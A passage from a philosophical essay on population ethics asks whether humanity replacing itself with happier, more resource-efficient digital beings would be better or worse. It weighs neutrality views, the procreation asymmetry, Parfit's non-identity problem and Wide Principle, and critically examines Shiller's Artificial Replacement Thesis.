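Broome's most serious objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Rabinowicz explains the objection with an example that has four possible worlds and at most three people. A dash means Cain never exists, and levels 1 and 3 are within the neutral range.

| Person | World A | World B | World C | World D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eve | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
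| Cain | — | 1 | 3 | — |

B is A with Cain added at a neutral level, so A is not better than B. C is better than B, since Cain gains two units and Eve loses only one. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A is not better than C. A is better than D because Eve is better off. If C were better than A, it would also be better than D, but C is D with Cain added at a neutral level, so C is not better than A. A and C cannot be equally good either, since A would then be better than B, so they must be incomparable.

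Broome finds this hard to believe. Going from A to C involves one bad thing, Eve's loss, and one neutral thing, Cain's existence at level 3. The net effect should be bad, but Cain's supposedly neutral existence cancels Eve's loss. Neutral additions can cancel gains too. If Eve went from level 1 to level 2 and Cain came into existence at level 1, the result would be incomparable with the original world, though it seems it should be better.

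The same reasoning applies to Violent Replacement without any formula. Suppose that in another outcome, Meagre Replacement, the living are at level 80 and the 100 billion digital beings are at level 1. If lives at level 1 are neutral, Empty Ending is not better than Meagre Replacement. Violent Replacement has the same people as Meagre Replacement, but the digital beings gain 799.9 trillion units in total and the living lose 320 billion. If the larger gain makes Violent Replacement better than Meagre Replacement, Empty Ending can't be better than Violent Replacement.

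Rabinowicz replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. He thinks we can explain value in terms of preferences. One outcome is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two outcomes are incomparable if different preferences between them are permissible. This account also helps with Broome's complaint that nothing explains the incomparability. In the usual examples, such as Sartre's student who is torn between his country and his family, different values conflict, whereas adding a person seems only to produce more of a single value. But if people may reasonably differ over how much a new life matters, this could explain the incomparability without a second kind of value.

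On this interpretation, Cain's existence can be neutral and still have weight. One person may give it enough weight to outweigh Eve's loss, and another may not. This makes greediness less mysterious, but it has the unpleasant consequence that, in the running case, it would be permissible to prefer that someone kill 8 billion people and replace them with digital beings, rather than that those people live out their lives. Rabinowicz's reply concerns the value of outcomes, so one could still say that the killing would violate the victims' rights. But someone with a person-affecting view might have expected the victims' losses to make the outcome worse as well.

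In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash also argues that views of this kind can withstand Broome's objections. On the views Qizilbash discusses, a world with an extra person at a neutral level is "on a par" with the same world without that person.

With the dominance clause, the pairwise principles of the previous section still imply that Violent Replacement is worse than Empty Ending. But if Violent Replacement is better than Meagre Replacement, then by transitivity Empty Ending is better than Meagre Replacement, and the principles imply that it is not. Their defenders must then either give up transitivity or deny that the digital beings' enormous gain could outweigh the losses of the living. The second option would be hard to defend impartially, since everyone concerned exists in both Violent and Meagre Replacement.

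### The procreation asymmetry

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines one button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and another that would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button would affect anyone else. Many people think that we may choose not to create Eve but must not create Zeke. The procreation asymmetry is the general claim that there is reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy people for their own sake.

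The asymmetry can favor one successor population over another. Suppose 1% of the next human generation, or 100 million people, would be at −20 and the rest would be at 80 as before. The resulting 2 billion units of misery would count against Human Future, and the good lives of the other 9.9 billion people would count for nothing. If no digital being were miserable, the asymmetry would favor Gentle Replacement over Human Future. It would favor Empty Ending just as strongly, because that outcome contains no misery either.

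The asymmetry would count against creating digital beings if they might be miserable. There are ten times as many digital beings as future humans, so a misery rate of 0.1% among digital beings would produce as many miserable lives as a rate of 1% among humans. If the rate were 1% for both groups, the asymmetry would favor Human Future over Gentle Replacement, and Empty Ending over both.

One way to justify the asymmetry is to appeal to what Parfit calls the No Complainants Claim, according to which an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone whom it has wronged. Zeke could complain about being created, but Eve could not complain about never being created. The No Complainants Claim is less restrictive than the narrow deontic principle because an act can wrong someone without being worse for them. Parfit mentions wrongs to people who have already died, so a defender of humanity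 could accept the claim and argue that ending the human line wrongs past generations. Neither the humans who would never be born nor, in Human Future, the digital beings who would never exist could complain.

Parfit thinks the claim has moral force and connects it with T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it is disallowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject. But he points out that people with good lives would have reason to be grateful to whoever caused them to exist. It may be more important to avoid giving people grounds for regret than to give them grounds for gratitude, but Parfit thinks this is only a difference of degree. Giving weight to gratitude would not help humanity here, because there would be 100 billion grateful digital beings with 8,000 units each, compared with 10 billion grateful humans with 80 each.

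### Roberts on whose losses count

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that human extinction would be the worst practically possible outcome. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines his arguments against the half of the asymmetry that concerns happy people. What she calls his parity argument starts from our concern for the miserable child. He argues that this child matters for its own sake before it exists, and has a great deal at stake in whether it comes to exist. The same is true of a happy child, so the prospect of happiness should count in favor of creating someone if the prospect of misery counts against it.

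Roberts accepts most of this but disagrees about which losses matter. Unlike McMahan, she thinks a happy life is better for a person than never existing, so she agrees that people who never exist suffer a loss. But she proposes the **loss distinction thesis**, on which a person's loss in an outcome counts against that outcome only if the person exists in it at some time. A miserable child's loss counts against the world where it is badly off, because the child exists there. The happy child who is never born suffers a loss only in a world where it never exists, so its loss doesn't count.

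In Gentle Replacement, each of the next 10 billion humans loses a life at level 80, and in Human Future, each of the 100 billion digital beings loses a life at level 8,000. Under the loss distinction thesis, none of these losses counts. The losses of living people in Violent Replacement do count, because these people exist in that outcome and could have been at level 80.

Roberts also offers a principle that implies Violent Replacement is worse than Empty Ending. When everyone in the smaller population also exists in the larger one, the larger outcome is worse if it is worse for someone who exists in it and the smaller outcome is worse for nobody who exists in the smaller outcome. Everyone in Empty Ending also exists in Violent Replacement, where they lose 40 units each. On Roberts's view, the digital beings would be worse off in Empty Ending, but they don't exist there. So this form of neutrality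 is not greedy in the way Broome describes.

Her account of extinction, **restricted neutrality**, also differs from the incomparability views in holding that, other things being equal, a world with an additional happy child is exactly as good as one without. This applies only when no other available option is better for the additional people. If a couple could have a child at wellbeing level 50 or the same child at level 80, having the child at 50 is worse than having no child, but having the child at 80 is just as good as having none.

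This restriction blocks the improvement argument. If Gentle Replacement and Human Future are the only options, they can be equally good. Once Improved Replacement is available, one digital being in Gentle Replacement is worse off than it could have been, so Gentle Replacement becomes worse than both other options. Improved Replacement and Human Future are then equally good. The restriction also allows Meagre Replacement to be worse than Empty Ending when Violent Replacement is available, because the digital beings could have been at 8,000 rather than 1. Roberts can therefore keep transitivity and still condemn the killing. But how two outcomes compare then depends on what else people could do, which Parfit rejects for the goodness of outcomes.

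Someone who finds the parity argument convincing may not find the loss distinction thesis much easier to accept than the asymmetry itself. Roberts's main claim is only that McMahan must rule out the thesis before he can conclude that extinction is bad, and that he can't rule it out by assuming that every loss matters equally. She also appeals to examples, such as that of a person who mistreats a kitten in their care and can't make up for it by bringing a different, happy kitten, or even twenty, into existence. Roberts uses this example against two-tier views, on which the losses of those who never exist count for something but less than ordinary losses. She objects that defenders of these views tend not to say how many new lives would make up for one existing child's loss.

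In his other argument, McMahan imagines populating a distant planet where many people would have good lives and a much smaller number would have bad ones. If only the bad lives count, it seems we must leave the planet empty. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to have children in the version of Human Future with 100 million miserable people. McMahan warns that the balance of moral reasons may favor extinction unless good lives can offset bad ones.

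Roberts responds by looking at the choice from each possible person's point of view. In that version of Human Future, each future human would have a 99% chance of being at 80 and a 1% chance of being at −20, for an expected level of 79. She compares a similar gamble to that of a parent who takes a small risk of disaster to give an existing child a very good chance of a much better life, which can be permissible even if it turns out badly. Having children could then be permissible without anyone's happiness offsetting someone else's misery. But Roberts still thinks the populated planet would be a worse outcome than the empty one. In the running case, her view would permit having children even though this led to a worse outcome than Gentle Replacement or Empty Ending.

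McMahan thinks that the happiness of future people is a reason to avoid extinction. His view gives defenders of a human future some support, but it may also support creating digital beings. If a life at 80 is worth creating for the sake of the person who would live it, it is hard to see why a life at 8,000 wouldn't be worth creating even more. McMahan himself sees a difficulty with how strong such reasons are. A weak reason to create happy people would make avoiding extinction matter less than many of us believe, while a strong one would mean that people ought to have children far more often than most of us would accept. A strong reason would also strengthen the case for creating digital beings.

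### Conditional reasons and suffering in good lives

Johann Frick defends the asymmetry by arguing that our reasons to make someone's life go well are conditional on that person's existence. For comparison, anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but this doesn't give people a reason to make more promises. Similarly, we could have strong reasons to look after whoever comes into existence without having any reason to create them.

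Frick also tries to explain why it would be wrong to create someone with a fairly good life when a different person with a better life could have been created instead. According to Pummer, Frick treats each possible person as having a standard that their life can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. On this account, if two standards are of the same kind, there is reason to create the person whose standard would be better satisfied. Pummer doubts that the standards are of the same kind in the relevant sense, since the person with the less good life has nothing to complain about.

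If a human life and a digital life have the same kind of standard, Frick's principle gives people who are going to create successors a reason to create the digital beings at 8,000. Otherwise, it gives them no reason either way.

Pummer's own view implies that there can be reasons both for and against creating a good life. Almost every good life includes some suffering, and Pummer thinks each person has a complaint about the suffering in their own life, even if they are glad to be alive overall. This suffering is a *requiring* reason not to create someone, so it can make creating them wrong. Happiness provides only a *permitting* reason, which can make an act permissible but never obligatory.

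Pummer explains permitting reasons with a case in which you can save a stranger from a boulder only by losing both your legs. There is an overall requiring reason to save the stranger, but the loss of your legs makes it permissible not to. In the same way, the happiness in a child's life can make it permissible to create that child despite the suffering. Pummer's example is Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Creating her is permissible if the alternative is to create nobody.

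The result changes if one could instead create Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. The requiring reason against creating Amy remains, but her happiness no longer makes creating her permissible, because she would have no more happiness than Bobby. So it would be wrong to create her. Pummer points out that this conclusion doesn't assume that it would be better for Amy never to exist, or that there is any reason to create Bobby for his own sake.

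If Bobby is a digital being, the view looks much less neutral about replacement. Suppose each future human would have a net welfare of 80, from 85 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, while each digital being would have 8,000 units of happiness and no suffering. If the only alternative to having children were Empty Ending, the children's happiness could make having them permissible. If Gentle Replacement is also available, their happiness no longer makes it permissible to choose them over the digital beings, who would have far more. Having human children would then be wrong unless something else justified it, such as the interests of people already alive. Pummer leaves open how to weigh those interests. The view could therefore permit having human children when there was no one else to create, but forbid it once people could create digital beings who did not suffer.

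Digital beings who suffered would have complaints too. If each had 5 units of suffering, the same as each human, there would be ten times as much suffering in Gentle Replacement as in Human Future. But Pummer also thinks that a person's happiness can partly "silence" the reason their own suffering gives against creating them, to the extent that they would be happier than the person one could create instead. In Pummer's example, Amy has 40 years of happiness, Bobby has 60, and both have six months of suffering. Bobby's extra happiness weakens the reason against creating him but not the reason against creating Amy, so it is wrong to create her. The digital beings' much greater happiness would similarly weaken the reasons against creating them. Whether this would make up for their larger numbers depends on how silencing works and how complaints add up, which Pummer does not settle.

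If neither group would suffer at all, Pummer's view would allow people to create either one, even though the digital beings would be happier. Pummer admits that such lives are hard to imagine. A human with such a life would have to grow up without ever being in pain, disappointed or even mildly bored.

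## The non-identity argument for better successors

Creating Amy instead of Bobby is not worse for Amy, who would otherwise never have existed. So if creating her is wrong, an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining how this is possible. It arises whenever a choice affects both how well future people will live and who those people will be.

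### Ruth, Sarah and Clare

Parfit introduces the problem with three cases:

- Ruth is pregnant, and her child will have a disease that kills at the age of forty. If she takes a painless treatment, the child will live to eighty.
- Sarah wants a child, but any child she conceives will have this disease and die at forty. It has no earlier effects, so the child's life will probably be well worth living.
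- Clare will have a child with the disease if she conceives now. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty.

It would clearly be wrong for Ruth to refuse the treatment, because that would be much worse for her child. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. But if Clare conceives now, her child can't complain in the way that Ruth's could. Waiting would not have given this child another forty years, because the child would never have existed.

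Parfit argues against the claim that Clare harms her child, or violates its rights, by giving it a life with such a disease. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, he replies, and Sarah does nothing wrong. The only relevant difference is that Clare could have had a different child, so whether her act is wrong depends on how well that child, who never exists, would have lived.

The replacement question has a similar structure. While nobody can build conscious machines, humanity is in Sarah's position, because people can only have human children, with a welfare level of about 80. Once people can create digital beings at 8,000, humanity is in Clare's position. The human children's lives would be just as good as before, but a different next generation could have far better ones. If Clare ought to wait, perhaps humanity ought to stop having children.

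### "Our descendants" as a role

The same problem arises on a larger scale when a society chooses an energy policy. In Parfit's example, the cheaper of two policies increases global warming. Several centuries later, the quality of life is much lower, and floods, droughts and heat waves kill many people. But the policy is not worse for any of them, because it changed the details of so many lives that different people would have been born under the more expensive policy.

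According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a split-second delay in conception would probably mean that a different sperm cell fertilised the egg. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. The encyclopedia quotes Parfit, who asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Parfit thought these effects spread over time, until two policies lead to quite different sets of people being born.

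The "10 billion humans at 80" in Human Future are therefore not a fixed set of people, because a different energy policy would replace nearly all of them with other humans. Someone who objects to Gentle Replacement on behalf of the humans it would displace is speaking for a group no more definite than the possible digital beings. And if we wronged possible people by causing others to exist instead, almost every major policy would wrong billions.

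"Our descendants" thus names a role that different individuals could fill. Parfit says the same of "her child". Conceiving now would be worse for Clare's child only if "her child" means whoever turns out to be her child. In this sense, replacement could be better for "the next generation", because whoever filled that role would be at 8,000 instead of 80.

Parfit worried that the energy case might make people less concerned about the remote effects of their policies. Hoffmann (2020), in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*, quotes an early paper in which Parfit was tempted to suppress the argument for this reason.

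### The No Difference View and principle Q

Parfit settles on the **No Difference View**, which holds that even though choosing the cheap policy is worse for no one, the reasons against it are as strong as they would be if the same people were going to exist either way. Others accept a **Two-Tier View**, which holds that there are reasons against such choices, but weaker ones.

In Matched Replacement, 10 billion digital beings with a well-being of 8,000 each exist instead of the next 10 billion humans, who would have had 80 each. In a second case, the next 10 billion people will be the same individuals whatever happens, and a painless treatment would raise each of them from 80 to 8,000. Withholding the treatment would deprive them of 79.2 trillion units of well-being in total, and hardly anyone would defend that. On the No Difference View, the reason to choose Matched Replacement over Human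 Future is just as strong as the reason to give the treatment.

On a Two-Tier View, the reason is weaker, so the interests of the living might outweigh it, but only if the discount were steep. If each of the 8 billion living people lost 10 units by giving up human children, the digital beings' advantage would have to count for less than 1/990 as much as an ordinary gain. Two-Tier Views don't by themselves specify a discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly objects that theories combining person-affecting and impersonal values can't be properly tested until their defenders explain how to balance the two.

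Parfit once proposed a principle for such cases. According to **Q**, if the same number of people would later exist in two outcomes, the outcome where those people have a lower quality of life is worse. Q applies whether or not the same people would exist in both outcomes, so it implies that Clare should wait and that Human Future is worse than Matched Replacement. It has no implications for Gentle Replacement, where ten times as many people come afterwards, or for Empty Ending.

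Parfit admitted that Q needed support from a wider theory that also covered different numbers of people. He later decided that relying on an impersonal principle had been a bad mistake, and turned to his wide person-affecting principle. He also thought we could usually ignore the effects of our choices on population size, because we can't predict whether they will increase or reduce it. That reason doesn't apply to replacement by digital beings, because the claim that they need fewer resources is partly a prediction that there could be many more of them.

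### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), develops this kind of reasoning into an argument for ending the human line. It has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects, such as ageing, unfulfillable desires, cruelty and arbitrary bias.
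3. **Future Nonmaleficence Principle:** we should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who they will be.
4. **Future Beneficence Principle:** we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we can do so at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, again even if our choice affects who they will be.
5. Land, energy, effort and raw materials are limited, and creating and sustaining artificial creatures would be a more effective use of them than sustaining humans.

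Shiller's conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race so that the resources can go to them.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and uses the third to support the fourth. He does not choose a theory of why we have obligations to the future, which might be that more happy people are better, or only that those who do exist should be as well off as possible. Leaving this open makes the argument harder to dismiss as a product of utilitarianism. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, criticises utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. But Shiller's argument starts from the claim that it is wrong to cause catastrophic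 warming for a small economic gain, which someone who rejects utilitarianism can also accept.

Shiller does not defend forcing replacement on people who object to it, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end with a single generation that has only artificial children, or dwindle over several generations. The last humans would need to live in relative comfort, which he thinks is possible because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. He does not claim that replacement is a strict obligation. People might have a right to reproductive autonomy that leaves them free to have human children, in which case replacing ourselves would be only the "good and decent" thing to do.

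These limits rule out Violent Replacement, but the Future Beneficence Principle may not do so by itself. In Violent Replacement, although each living person loses half the well-being in their life, their total loss is small compared with the gain in their successors' well-being. To rule it out, the principle would have to limit how much any individual can lose, or Shiller would have to appeal to a separate right not to be killed.

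### From not harming to benefiting

The argument depends mostly on the step from the third premise to the fourth. Many people would agree that we mustn't ruin the lives of future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, but doubt that we must make those lives as good as we can. Shiller considers two ways to justify this difference.

The first is the distinction between doing and allowing. Perhaps polluters actively produce worse lives, while people who decline to make sacrifices for the future merely allow lives to be worse. Shiller finds this distinction suspect in general. He thinks much of its appeal comes from a different distinction, between intending a bad effect and merely foreseeing it. That distinction doesn't separate his two principles, since neither involves intentions.

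A more specific difficulty arises when who will exist is not yet settled. When we allow someone to remain badly off, there is a person we could have helped. But none of the humans at 80 in Human Future could have been at 8,000, because they don't exist in Gentle Replacement. Having children is also something people do, so it is hard to describe it as merely allowing the next generation to be human.

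However, a critic could distinguish the two principles in another way. The cheap energy policy causes floods and heat waves that kill people who exist, and one might condemn it for this reason alone, without asking how well a different population would have lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes views on which a choice can harm or wrong someone without making them worse off. If such a view explains why pollution is wrong, it supports the Future Nonmaleficence Principle but not replacement, since parents who give a child a good human life don't harm the child in any comparable way.

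Parfit objects that this strategy can't explain why Clare should wait. The critic might accept this and say that Clare is free to conceive now. Her case is the closest to replacement, so the critic can keep the usual judgement about pollution while denying that humanity must let better-off beings replace it. The critic would have to give up the widespread belief that Clare should wait, but some people may find that easier than accepting Shiller's conclusion.

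The second proposed difference is between lowering well-being and failing to raise it. Shiller replies that if our choices determine who will exist, we can do little to raise or lower the well-being of any particular person in the far future. We can only choose between different groups with different levels of well-being. A requirement not to lower well-being can then only mean that we must not choose the lower overall level, which amounts to requiring us to choose the higher one.

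One could avoid this by measuring changes from the course history is already on. If that course leads to Human Future, then having children doesn't lower future well-being, and replacement is an optional improvement. Shiller doubts that there is a good way to identify such a course when the future depends so much on what we decide. Appealing to what humans have always done doesn't help much either, because burning fossil fuels is also an established practice, and continuing to burn them wouldn't count as lowering future well-being on this view.

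Shiller's further argument doesn't depend on these distinctions. Most policies with large effects on the far future will do both harm and good. If only the harm mattered, we might have to reject policies that were good on the whole, so benefits to future people must have some moral weight. But this may not be enough, because under Pummer's distinction between permitting and requiring reasons, the benefits could justify the harms without giving anyone a reason to produce them for their own sake. For example, building a new power grid might be permissible because of the good it will do, even if nobody had to build it.

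A critic might also propose a threshold, so that we must leave our successors with decent lives but needn't do more. This would condemn depletion and permit Human Future. But when identities are fixed, it would also permit Ruth to refuse a treatment that would raise her child from 80 to 8,000, which seems wrong. To avoid this, the critic would have to apply the threshold only to choices that determine who exists, which again denies the No Difference View.

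### Procreative beneficence

Shiller compares his position with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence. According to this principle, people should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, based on the available information. Savulescu originally had medical choices in mind, such as using genetic information to avoid having a child with a harmful condition. Shiller extends the principle to artificial children. He thinks it is morally irrelevant that they "are made of silicon" and that their parents don't produce them biologically.

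Savulescu's principle does not depend on any complaint a child could make. In "wrongful life" lawsuits, a child with a genetic disorder claims it was harmed because doctors failed to offer its parents adequate testing. Most courts have rejected such claims, partly because better testing would have led the parents to have a different child. Someone can agree with the courts and still think the parents should have chosen a different child.

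It is less clear that the principle covers digital beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that it may not have been wrong for your parents to have you, even if one of them could have had a better-off child with a genetically superior partner. A digital being seems even further from being one of the couple's own possible children. If the principle covers only those children, it doesn't support replacement. If it covers any child whom either of them could help to create, many ordinary parents have violated it. Shiller could answer that leaving a partner one loves is a large sacrifice, and that his principle requires only comparatively small ones. But for many people, giving up the chance of human children would also be a large sacrifice.

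Another criticism is that procreative beneficence considers only the child and ignores society. BioEdge reports that Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder would supplement it with "procreative altruism" for this reason. Procreative altruism might favour human children if digital ones were dangerous or if human parents and communities gained a great deal from having successors like themselves. It might favour digital children if they were kinder and used fewer resources. Shiller has a different reason for not relying on Savulescu's principle. He thinks that much of the reason for replacement comes from the generations after the first, since a lasting utopia would go on producing benefits.

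### Better lives at a lower cost

The argument also depends on artificial lives being better than the best human lives people could achieve. Shiller considers the objection that we could instead improve humans through medicine and genetic engineering. He replies that designing good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that didn't evolve to be easily repaired. A critic can reasonably doubt this prediction, but Shiller also points out that even perfected humans would need food and space, so digital beings could still use fewer resources.

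The resources each successor needs matter less if people think it would be good to have fewer successors with better lives. Suppose medicine could raise human welfare to 8,000, but each human still needed ten times as many resources as a digital being. Under Q, 10 billion humans and 10 billion digital beings would then be equally good. The only remaining advantage of digital beings would be that the same resources could support more of them, or that some resources would be left over.

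Another objection is that lives can be too perfect. Perhaps achievements matter because they are difficult, and a life without any risk of failure would be happy but meaningless. Shiller accepts that this may be true, but replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limitations would be best for them, including a limited lifespan or a tendency to fail in love. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. This reply is convincing if the value of an obstacle depends only on what it is like to face it, but less so if overcoming an obstacle matters less when someone has put it there for your benefit.

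### Whether digital beings are a future generation

Shiller's principles concern "future generations", and one might object that digital beings are not a generation of us. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli connects this objection to the question of what we are. Animalists think each of us is a human organism, so no digital being could be one of us. On psychological approaches, we are minds or selves, so a digital being with a sufficiently similar mind might be one of us.

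Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage causes our successors to evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and appreciates most of our culture. Homo sapiens would be gone, but it isn't obvious that we would be extinct. The challenge is to find a conception of "us" that includes such descendants but excludes dangerous AI systems. Some writers define humanity broadly, and Sauchelli quotes Toby Ord's proposal that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

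Whether we can have duties to future digital beings only if they belong to our community depends on why we have duties to the future. If we have them because our choices will affect how well someone lives, membership is irrelevant. Leaving toxic waste for digital beings would be no more acceptable than leaving it for humans. But if we have these duties because we belong to a community that passes things on to its heirs, digital beings would have to qualify as its heirs. A critic can't exclude them merely because they will exist only if we decide to create them, since that is also true of the next human generation.

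Direct replies to Shiller seem to be rare. Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) argues that humans were doing what he describes before AI. Language and writing are artificial, since people have to learn them, and they have made human lives better. This may weaken the contrast between natural humans and artificial successors. But the people who learned to write went on having human children, so their example doesn't show whether humanity should stop doing so.

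Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more cautious than Shiller about AI successors. They treat them as insurance in case runaway climate change or a deadly pandemic destroys humanity. Their choice is therefore between digital successors and something like Empty Ending. Someone could welcome digital beings in that situation and still prefer Human Future whenever it is available.

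### From equal to unequal numbers

Clare chooses between one child and another, whereas Gentle Replacement involves 100 billion digital beings instead of 10 billion humans. Some theorists deliberately limit their principles to cases where one person would replace exactly one other, so those principles provide no direct argument for Gentle Replacement.

Even if Q never compares outcomes with different numbers of people, it implies that every future with new humans would be worse than some fully digital one that people could bring about. For any such human future, there could be another with the same number of people in which digital beings take the humans' places and use fewer resources. Q implies that this second future is better.

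Ten billion digital beings would need only a tenth of the resources that 10 billion humans need. Using the saved resources to create more digital beings would make the numbers unequal. Shiller wants to devote our resources to sustaining artificial creatures, and his suggestion that the resources would "go a lot farther" seems to assume that it is good to have more such lives. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people could reject this assumption but would still face the argument for replacing humans with an equal number of digital beings.

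Shiller's thesis also requires the successors' lives to be significantly better than human lives, so unlike total utilitarianism, it does not support Crowded Replacement, where each digital being is only at level 1.

### Boonin's alternative

Shiller says that sceptics could deny that we owe much to future generations, though he considers this an extreme view with few adherents. Boonin comes close to it. His solution to the non-identity problem is that an act that is worse for no one is not wrong, even if it makes things go much worse. This undermines the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, so Shiller's argument fails before it reaches the question of benefits.

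Boonin acknowledges that his view has implausible consequences. One of his examples is Wilma, who conceives a child with a genetic disease because taking pills that would lead to a different, healthy child is inconvenient. Another is a wealthy society that gains slightly from an energy policy whose toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later. Boonin calls the claim that this policy isn't wrong the "Even More Implausible Conclusion". He accepts it because he thinks every other solution is worse.

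He also tries to explain why we find it so hard to believe. When people are badly off in ordinary life, it is often because someone has made them worse off. We may expect the same in non-identity cases, where it doesn't hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people who have studied the problem keep the difference clearly in mind and still think it wrong to deplete the Earth's resources.

If Boonin is right, humanity does nothing wrong by having children when it could have created better-off digital beings. But his view also permits Gentle Replacement, so it removes a reason to end the human line without giving a reason to continue it.

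David Heyd takes the more radical position that we can't compare existing with never existing, so creating someone can't harm them even if their life is miserable. He thinks such choices are neither wrong nor permissible, because they fall outside ordinary ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some of what he writes suggests that this applies even when the same person could have had a better life, as long as we could also have chosen not to create them. If so, engineers who could make 100 billion digital beings happy might not wrong them by making the same beings miserable instead. Heyd could still object if the living suffered as a result, since he notes that a choice can be wrong because of its effects on others.

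Parfit's reply to Boonin implies that it would be wrong to choose whichever of Human Future and Gentle Replacement was much worse, as long as the other was worse for nobody and had no other moral flaw. Outside the running case, many people want children and would be worse off without them, so the reply would not show that having children was wrong. A large burden could excuse Wilma for having the child with the disease, but that wouldn't show that her choice would be innocent if having the healthy child were no burden. Similarly, a strong wish for human children might justify having them even if digital successors would make the outcome better. Parfit's reply doesn't settle whether they would, and Q can't either, because it would have to compare 10 billion humans with 100 billion digital beings.

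## Parfit's wide person-affecting principle

Parfit already knew of a principle that allows this comparison when he proposed Q. He considered and rejected it in 1984, but later adopted a version of it in the paper on future people that he submitted to a journal on 1 January 2017. He died early the next morning, before he could write a conclusion.

On the **Wide Principle**, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it is less good for people, in that it benefits the people in it less than the other outcome would benefit its own. The two groups don't have to overlap. If Clare conceives now, she benefits her child less than she could have benefited a different child by waiting, and the cheap energy policy is worse in the same way. Unlike Q, the principle also applies when the outcomes contain different numbers of people, and it favours Gentle Replacement over Human Future.

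### The principle in *Reasons and Persons*

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, first considers the complaint that total utilitarians treat people as containers for value. He quotes Mackay, who compares sentient beings to boilers. An engineer picks the boilers that best turn coal into steam, and according to Mackay, justice means picking the beings that best turn resources into happiness. Parfit calls this the Steam Production Model and says one could call it a grotesque distortion of morality. The model closely resembles the argument that digital beings should replace us because they would get more well-being out of the same resources.

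Narveson combines the person-affecting approach with the claim that we can't benefit people by creating them. Parfit noticed that someone could accept the approach but reject this claim. If creating people can benefit them, we can compare two outcomes by how much each benefits the people who exist in it. On the Wide Total Principle, the best outcome gives people the largest sum of benefits, and on the Wide Average Principle, it gives them the largest average benefit.

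The Wide Total Principle implies what Parfit calls the **Repugnant Conclusion**. For any population of people with very good lives, it would be better if some much larger population existed instead, whose lives were barely worth living. By this standard, Crowded Replacement is better than Human Future. Parfit had hoped that a person-affecting approach would help avoid such results, but found that it made them harder to avoid. It is fairly easy to deny that a world is better for containing more happiness, but harder to deny that it is better if people receive more benefits.

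The Wide Average Principle does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has other problems. In one of Parfit's examples, Adam and Eve have excellent lives and no children. The principle implies that this is better than a history in which millions of people have lives almost as good as theirs. Parfit therefore accepted neither principle in 1984 and went on looking for a better one.

### Existential benefits

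The Wide Principle depends on the idea that creating people can benefit them. McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, uses **existential benefit** for the good that someone receives when an act causes them to exist with a life worth living, and existential harm for what they receive if the life is bad for them. Like Broome, McMahan denies that existing can be *better* for a person than never existing, but he thinks it can be *good* for that person.

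Parfit considers an argument that this is impossible:

1. An outcome benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us.
2. Never existing would not have been worse for us, since there would have been no "us".
3. So causing us to exist cannot have benefited us.

Parfit rejects the first premise because he thinks that benefits are intrinsic. We can't tell how good a sports team is without knowing how it does against other teams, so the goodness of a team is essentially comparative. Friendship, by contrast, is good in itself, which is why having friends is better than having none. A good life can likewise be good for the person living it, whatever the alternative would have been.

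The argument is clearer for bad lives. Parfit imagines that either Sam will exist and suffer for fifty years, or he will never exist. If all harms were comparative, creating Sam could not harm him, because there would otherwise have been no Sam to be better off. But if Sam already existed, filling his life with suffering would plainly harm him, and Parfit sees no reason why the same life would be less bad for Sam if we caused it by creating him.

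Many people who accept this about Sam still deny that creating a happy person benefits that person. Parfit thinks this combination is indefensible. In his view, someone could claim that harms and benefits are both comparative or both intrinsic, but not that harms are intrinsic while benefits are comparative. He allows at most that our reasons not to harm people could be stronger than our reasons to benefit them.

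Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, explains how the Wide Principle connects the claim that a life would be good for the person living it to the claim that a world without that person is worse. If Sally exists with a good life, that outcome is good for her, while an outcome without her is not good for anyone in the same way, so the outcome with Sally is better. Pummer would resist this step because he thinks people who never exist can have no "ghostly" complaints, so there is nothing to be said, from Sally's point of view, against leaving her out. He could accept that Sally's life would benefit her and still deny that this gives anyone a reason to create her.

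### How narrow comparisons go wrong

Parfit's main argument for the Wide Principle is that the Weak Narrow Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people, gives bad results. In his Case Two, three people could exist, but only two of them exist in each outcome. The numbers are the ages they live to, and nothing else differs.

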